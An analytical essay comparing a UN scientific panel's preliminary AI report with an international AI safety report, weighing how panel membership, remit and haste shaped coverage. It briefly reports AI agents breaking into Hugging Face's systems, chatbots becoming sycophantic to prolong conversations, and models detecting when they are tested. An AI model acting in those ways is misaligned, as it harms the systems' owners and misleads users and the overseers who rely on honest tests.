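Four of the eight headings in the UN panel's evidence chapter concern who has AI and who can shape or use it. The other four cover testing, AI agents, the erosion of "shared reality", and human rights, including children's rights. The longest chapter follows the panel's seven working groups, so half the text is organized by how members divided the work.

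The next table compares how much space the two reports give to six subjects. For the safety report, the figures are the page lengths of sections in the table of contents. The UN panel spread most subjects over several chapters, so its figures come from a rough hand count of the paragraphs, bullet points and boxes mainly about each subject, out of about 13,000 words. The count excludes the executive summary, captions and references. A passage on two subjects, such as sexual deepfakes of children, counts towards both.

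| Subject | Safety report (share of pages) | UN report (share of words) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 20% | 17% |
| Loss of control | 6% | 4% |
| Labour | 4% | 3% |
| Concentration of power | No section | 5% |
| Children's rights | No section | 4% |
| Language inequality | No section | 4% |

Another reader might change the UN figures by a point or two, and the one for misuse by more, because the line between persuasion and misuse is unclear. The writers may also have considered a subject marked "No section". For example, in a foreword to the safety report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw includes concentration of power among the challenges it reviews.

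The two panels gave similar shares of their reports to the three subjects that have sections in both. But within misuse, biological and chemical risks get seven pages in the safety report and one paragraph of about 50 words in the UN report, in a list of evidence gaps. This is partly because the UN panel isn't allowed to cover military uses, which its members took to exclude some chemical and biological risks. Pouget and colleagues had warned in a Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on AI risks. This happened much more to biological risks than to loss of control.

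Only about three of the UN panel's 40 members have a clear background in AI safety, yet critics have read its report as tilted towards the dangers of the most advanced AI. The word count offers little support for this reading, since the report spends about as many words on loss of control as on languages or on children.

The summary and the publicity support it better. Loss of control takes up about 7% of the executive summary, which mentions language inequality only in passing. The central warning on the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the press release, in which Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause "catastrophic harm", while Ressa was more concerned with "the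 forces driving AI forward". Someone who read only the summary and the news would think the panel had written more about loss of control than it had.

### Traces of particular members

The clearest verbal link between the reports is the phrase "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues use it to mean that governments can act too early and entrench measures that do not work, or wait for proof and leave society exposed. The UN panel adopted the phrase, citing the safety report, but mostly kept the second risk, that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to act. The British scholar David Collingridge had already described in 1980 how a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects, so a panel without Bengio could have made the same point in other words.

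Bengio links the UN panel to the 2026 safety report, as do two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers to the report. The UN panel cites that report or its October 2025 update eight times.

"Shared reality" is Ressa's phrase. According to the United Nations transcript, she told reporters at the launch that without facts there is no truth, without truth no trust, and without all three no shared reality, and said she had been repeating this for a decade. The subject would probably have come up without her, since the safety report has seven pages on influence and manipulation. The UN panel's proposed remedy looks more like her work. Its members want governments to look beyond individual false posts to the systems that target and amplify them, which Ressa described at the launch as "the stuff I know really well". But she credited other women on the panel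 with that section, and no reference names her as an author.

Another panel member, Sonia Livingstone, specializes in children's rights. The report has one section with children's rights in its title and another with child safety, and the panel plans a separate brief on the subject. The report also cites three papers she co-wrote. One of them, on age-appropriate social media, is among the sources for a sentence about AI toys, which suggests that somebody chose a paper they already knew. But the panel also cites UNICEF, UNESCO and the ITU on children and AI, so a UN report might have covered the subject even if she had not been on the panel.

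Panel members wrote or co-wrote at least 17 of the 386 references in the United Nations report, or about 4%. This is weak evidence by itself that membership changed what the report covers. As at the IPCC, people chosen for their knowledge of a field have usually published in it, and leaving out their work could make the review worse.

Citing a member's paper matters more when a finding rests on it alone. The panel estimates that over 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations for inclusion in AI systems. Its only source for the figure is a 2026 preprint co-written by Anna Korhonen, a panel member. The panel also adapted an article by Schölkopf and Léon Bottou, including its diagram, for a full-page box on why language models write fluently but not always truthfully. Both sources may be excellent, but a panel member who doubted either one had to challenge a colleague.

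Links to employers are harder to spot because the report lists members only by country. In the health section, the panel describes an AI assistant in "a national digital health application" that was 93% accurate in first assessments of patients, against 85% for a foreign rival. The panel names neither product, but it cites a trade-press article about an assistant from Sber Health. That assistant runs on GigaChat, a model from Sberbank, the Russian bank where panel member Andrei Neznamov works. The panel also names GigaChat among open models and lists AI Journey, a conference Sberbank organises, among the places where developers and governments meet.

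Outsiders do not know who proposed these passages. Members may have wanted examples from outside the United States and China, and a company can get attention without having an employee on the panel. Anthropic has none, but it is the listed author of four references, and its Mythos model dominates a box that runs over two pages. The report should still have disclosed that a favourable result concerned a member's employer.

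### Salvaggio's criticism of the definition of AI

Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at Cambridge, makes the most specific claim about one member's influence. He argues that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, and that Bengio's concern with existential risk shows in the wording. He worries that officials who think of AI as something that acts by itself may try to control the machine and forget to hold its developers responsible.

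He compares four definitions, two of them from the OECD.

| Definition | The system's objectives | Its autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Varies between systems; no mention of design |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | "designed to operate" again |
| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Varies between systems; no mention of design |

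The UN panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and says modern ones learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio objects that data is other people's work that companies choose and process, not something the machine has lived through.

He is right about the definition. The sentences after it mention people as the source of "human cultural traces" such as texts and images, but not as developers. He is also right about some later passages. For example, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated flattery, to prolong conversations, but companies trained the chatbots on people's ratings of their answers and then released them.

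He goes too far in saying that responsible people are "effectively absent" from the rest of the report. The one exception he allows, and considers sensible, is a bullet point that blames harm on design and deployment decisions. But the panel also writes that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", and says companies need legal incentives to build safer systems.

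Salvaggio also complains that the evidence chapter relies on test scores without acknowledging their limits, but the chapter explains that models may have memorised the answers, that many tests have become too easy, and that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. His criticism about the workers who label data is more accurate. The panel mentions human-labelled data as a bottleneck, and annotation as one stage of a supply chain that needs more study, but does not discuss the workers' conditions.

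The evidence that Bengio shaped the definition is weak. The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, more than two years before the UN panel had any members. Computer scientists have long described machine learning as improvement through experience, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Schölkopf is a director, describes its subject as perception, action and learning. The wording may come from the field that 32 of the 40 members share. Membership would still have shaped the definition, but through the panel's mix of disciplines rather than one co-chair's fears. A lawyer or sociologist might have begun the definition with who makes and sells the systems.

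Bengio's remarks at the launch also fit Salvaggio's account poorly. He told reporters that AI is "not some God-given thing" and that people develop it "under societal rules and incentives".

### Other explanations for what the reports emphasise

The panels cover different subjects mostly because their remits differ. The 2026 safety report covers only emerging risks, so its lack of sections on children and languages is weak evidence of what its writers think is important. Bengio also chaired the broader 2025 edition, so reports with the same chair can list quite different risks.

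The UN's existing policies may also affect what the report covers. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that since 2019 the UN has treated the spread of AI as necessary for economic development. On this view, the panel's sections on infrastructure, skills and adoption continue that policy, regardless of who its members are. He credits the panel with confronting the concentration of AI more directly than earlier UN documents did. Its members could be the reason, but companies had also become much more powerful in the meantime.

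The available research does little to explain why two reports published five months apart differ, because both panels could draw on nearly the same studies. It better explains weaknesses the reports share. The UN panel points out that economic studies of AI concentrate on rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. Bengio told reporters that studies of AI and jobs take a year or two, and by then the technology has moved on.

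The UN panel was also short of time. Ressa said the members wrote the report in "about a month and a half", while the planning phase of the 2026 safety report alone lasted from February to July 2025. The UN report shows some signs of haste. The same figures on AI persuasion appear in two chapters, and the study behind them is listed twice in the references. Lack of time probably increases the influence of individual members, since people in a hurry rely on the papers and examples they already know. If the panel's priorities mirror its members' research, as Tucker and colleagues charge, the deadline could be part of the reason.

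Staff may have shaped the text too. The United Nations report credits three people from the United Nations University with editing and drafting support, and names nine rapporteurs, including three from UNESCO and two from the UN human rights office. The drafting staff answered to the panel on content. Ten of the report's references are to UNESCO publications, though some are repeats. The rapporteurs may have suggested these, but UNESCO publishes so much on education and AI that the panel's members could easily have found them on their own.

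Events can change what a panel plans to cover. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI named possible subjects for its briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, but not loss of control. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the panel's first brief was about that incident. The panel concluded that it combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. A panel with a different co-chair might have given the incident less weight, but it could hardly have ignored it.

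### Why two agencies disagreed about glyphosate

In a well-documented case, two health agencies disagreed about whether the weedkiller glyphosate can cause cancer. In March 2015, the cancer agency IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU, concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Critics of each agency blamed its experts, but the agencies differed in much more than who their experts were.

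| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Judge whether a substance can cause cancer | Advise on whether the EU should keep allowing it |
| Substance | Glyphosate and products that contain it | Glyphosate alone |
| Evidence | Publicly available studies | Public studies and manufacturers' unpublished ones |
| Experts | 17 scientists without declared conflicts of interest | EFSA staff and experts from national agencies |

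The disagreement arose partly because IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer at all, while regulators assess risk at realistic doses. That difference doesn't fully explain it, because EFSA also reached a conclusion on hazard. The choice of substance mattered too, because weedkillers contain chemicals besides the active ingredient, and some studies that found DNA damage had tested the whole product.

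The evidence each body admits can considerably change the balance of results. Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist, compared IARC's evidence on genetic damage with that of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had also cleared glyphosate. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished studies that manufacturers had commissioned, and 99% of these found no damage. IARC relied mostly on peer-reviewed studies, and about 70% of these found damage. Benbrook had been an expert witness for people suing the manufacturer, but others can check his count.

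The agencies also judged some of the same mouse experiments differently. IARC gave weight to whether tumours became more common as the dose rose, while the European assessors at first relied on comparing each dosed group with undosed animals. Different experts might have chosen differently, though each agency also had its own guidelines. This case can't show how much the choice of experts mattered, because the agencies also differed in their purpose, the substance they assessed and the evidence they used.

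The two AI panels are slightly easier to compare. Both accepted much the same kinds of evidence, including preprints and companies' own documents, so rules of evidence are unlikely to explain why their reports differ. But the panels had different questions as well as different members, and we can't fully separate the effects of each by reading the finished reports.

### How to isolate the effect of membership

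The UN panel's future reports will provide a partial test of whether membership affects coverage. The next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027. The members and remit should be the same, but the panel will have had far longer to write it. If the emphases are also the same, haste probably did not cause them. All 40 members' terms end in February 2029. If a new panel with the same remit then wrote a very different report, membership would be a likely reason, although AI and the research on it will also have changed.

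To test the effect of membership, organisers could give two panels the same question, papers, deadline and staff, but fill most of one panel with AI researchers and the other with a mix of disciplines. The two existing bodies could try this on a single question, as long as Bengio served on no more than one of them.

Comparing one panel of AI researchers with one mixed panel would not be enough to show that membership changes what a report covers, because groups of similar people also reach different conclusions. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data on football and asked whether referees were more likely to send off players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs readily explained the variation.

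Suppose that the share of text on jobs varies between panels of the same kind with a standard deviation of four percentage points. With ten panels of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be

4 × √(2/10) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The experiment would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points. With one panel of each kind, the true difference would have to be about 16 points to give the same chance of detection, and the organisers could not learn how much similar panels vary.

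With 24 panels, organisers could test two versions each of the question, the evidence and the membership in one experiment. Each of the eight combinations would get three panels, and every comparison would still be between two groups of 12. The panels could be small, perhaps five people working for a week, and the UN already has a list of more than 2,500 unsuccessful applicants to invite. Readers who did not know who wrote each report would measure how much space each risk received and how confident the conclusions were.

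Panel members also influence a report by deciding which questions to ask and where to look for answers. Giving every panel the same question and papers would hide this influence, so some panels should get only a broad remit and choose their own subjects and papers.
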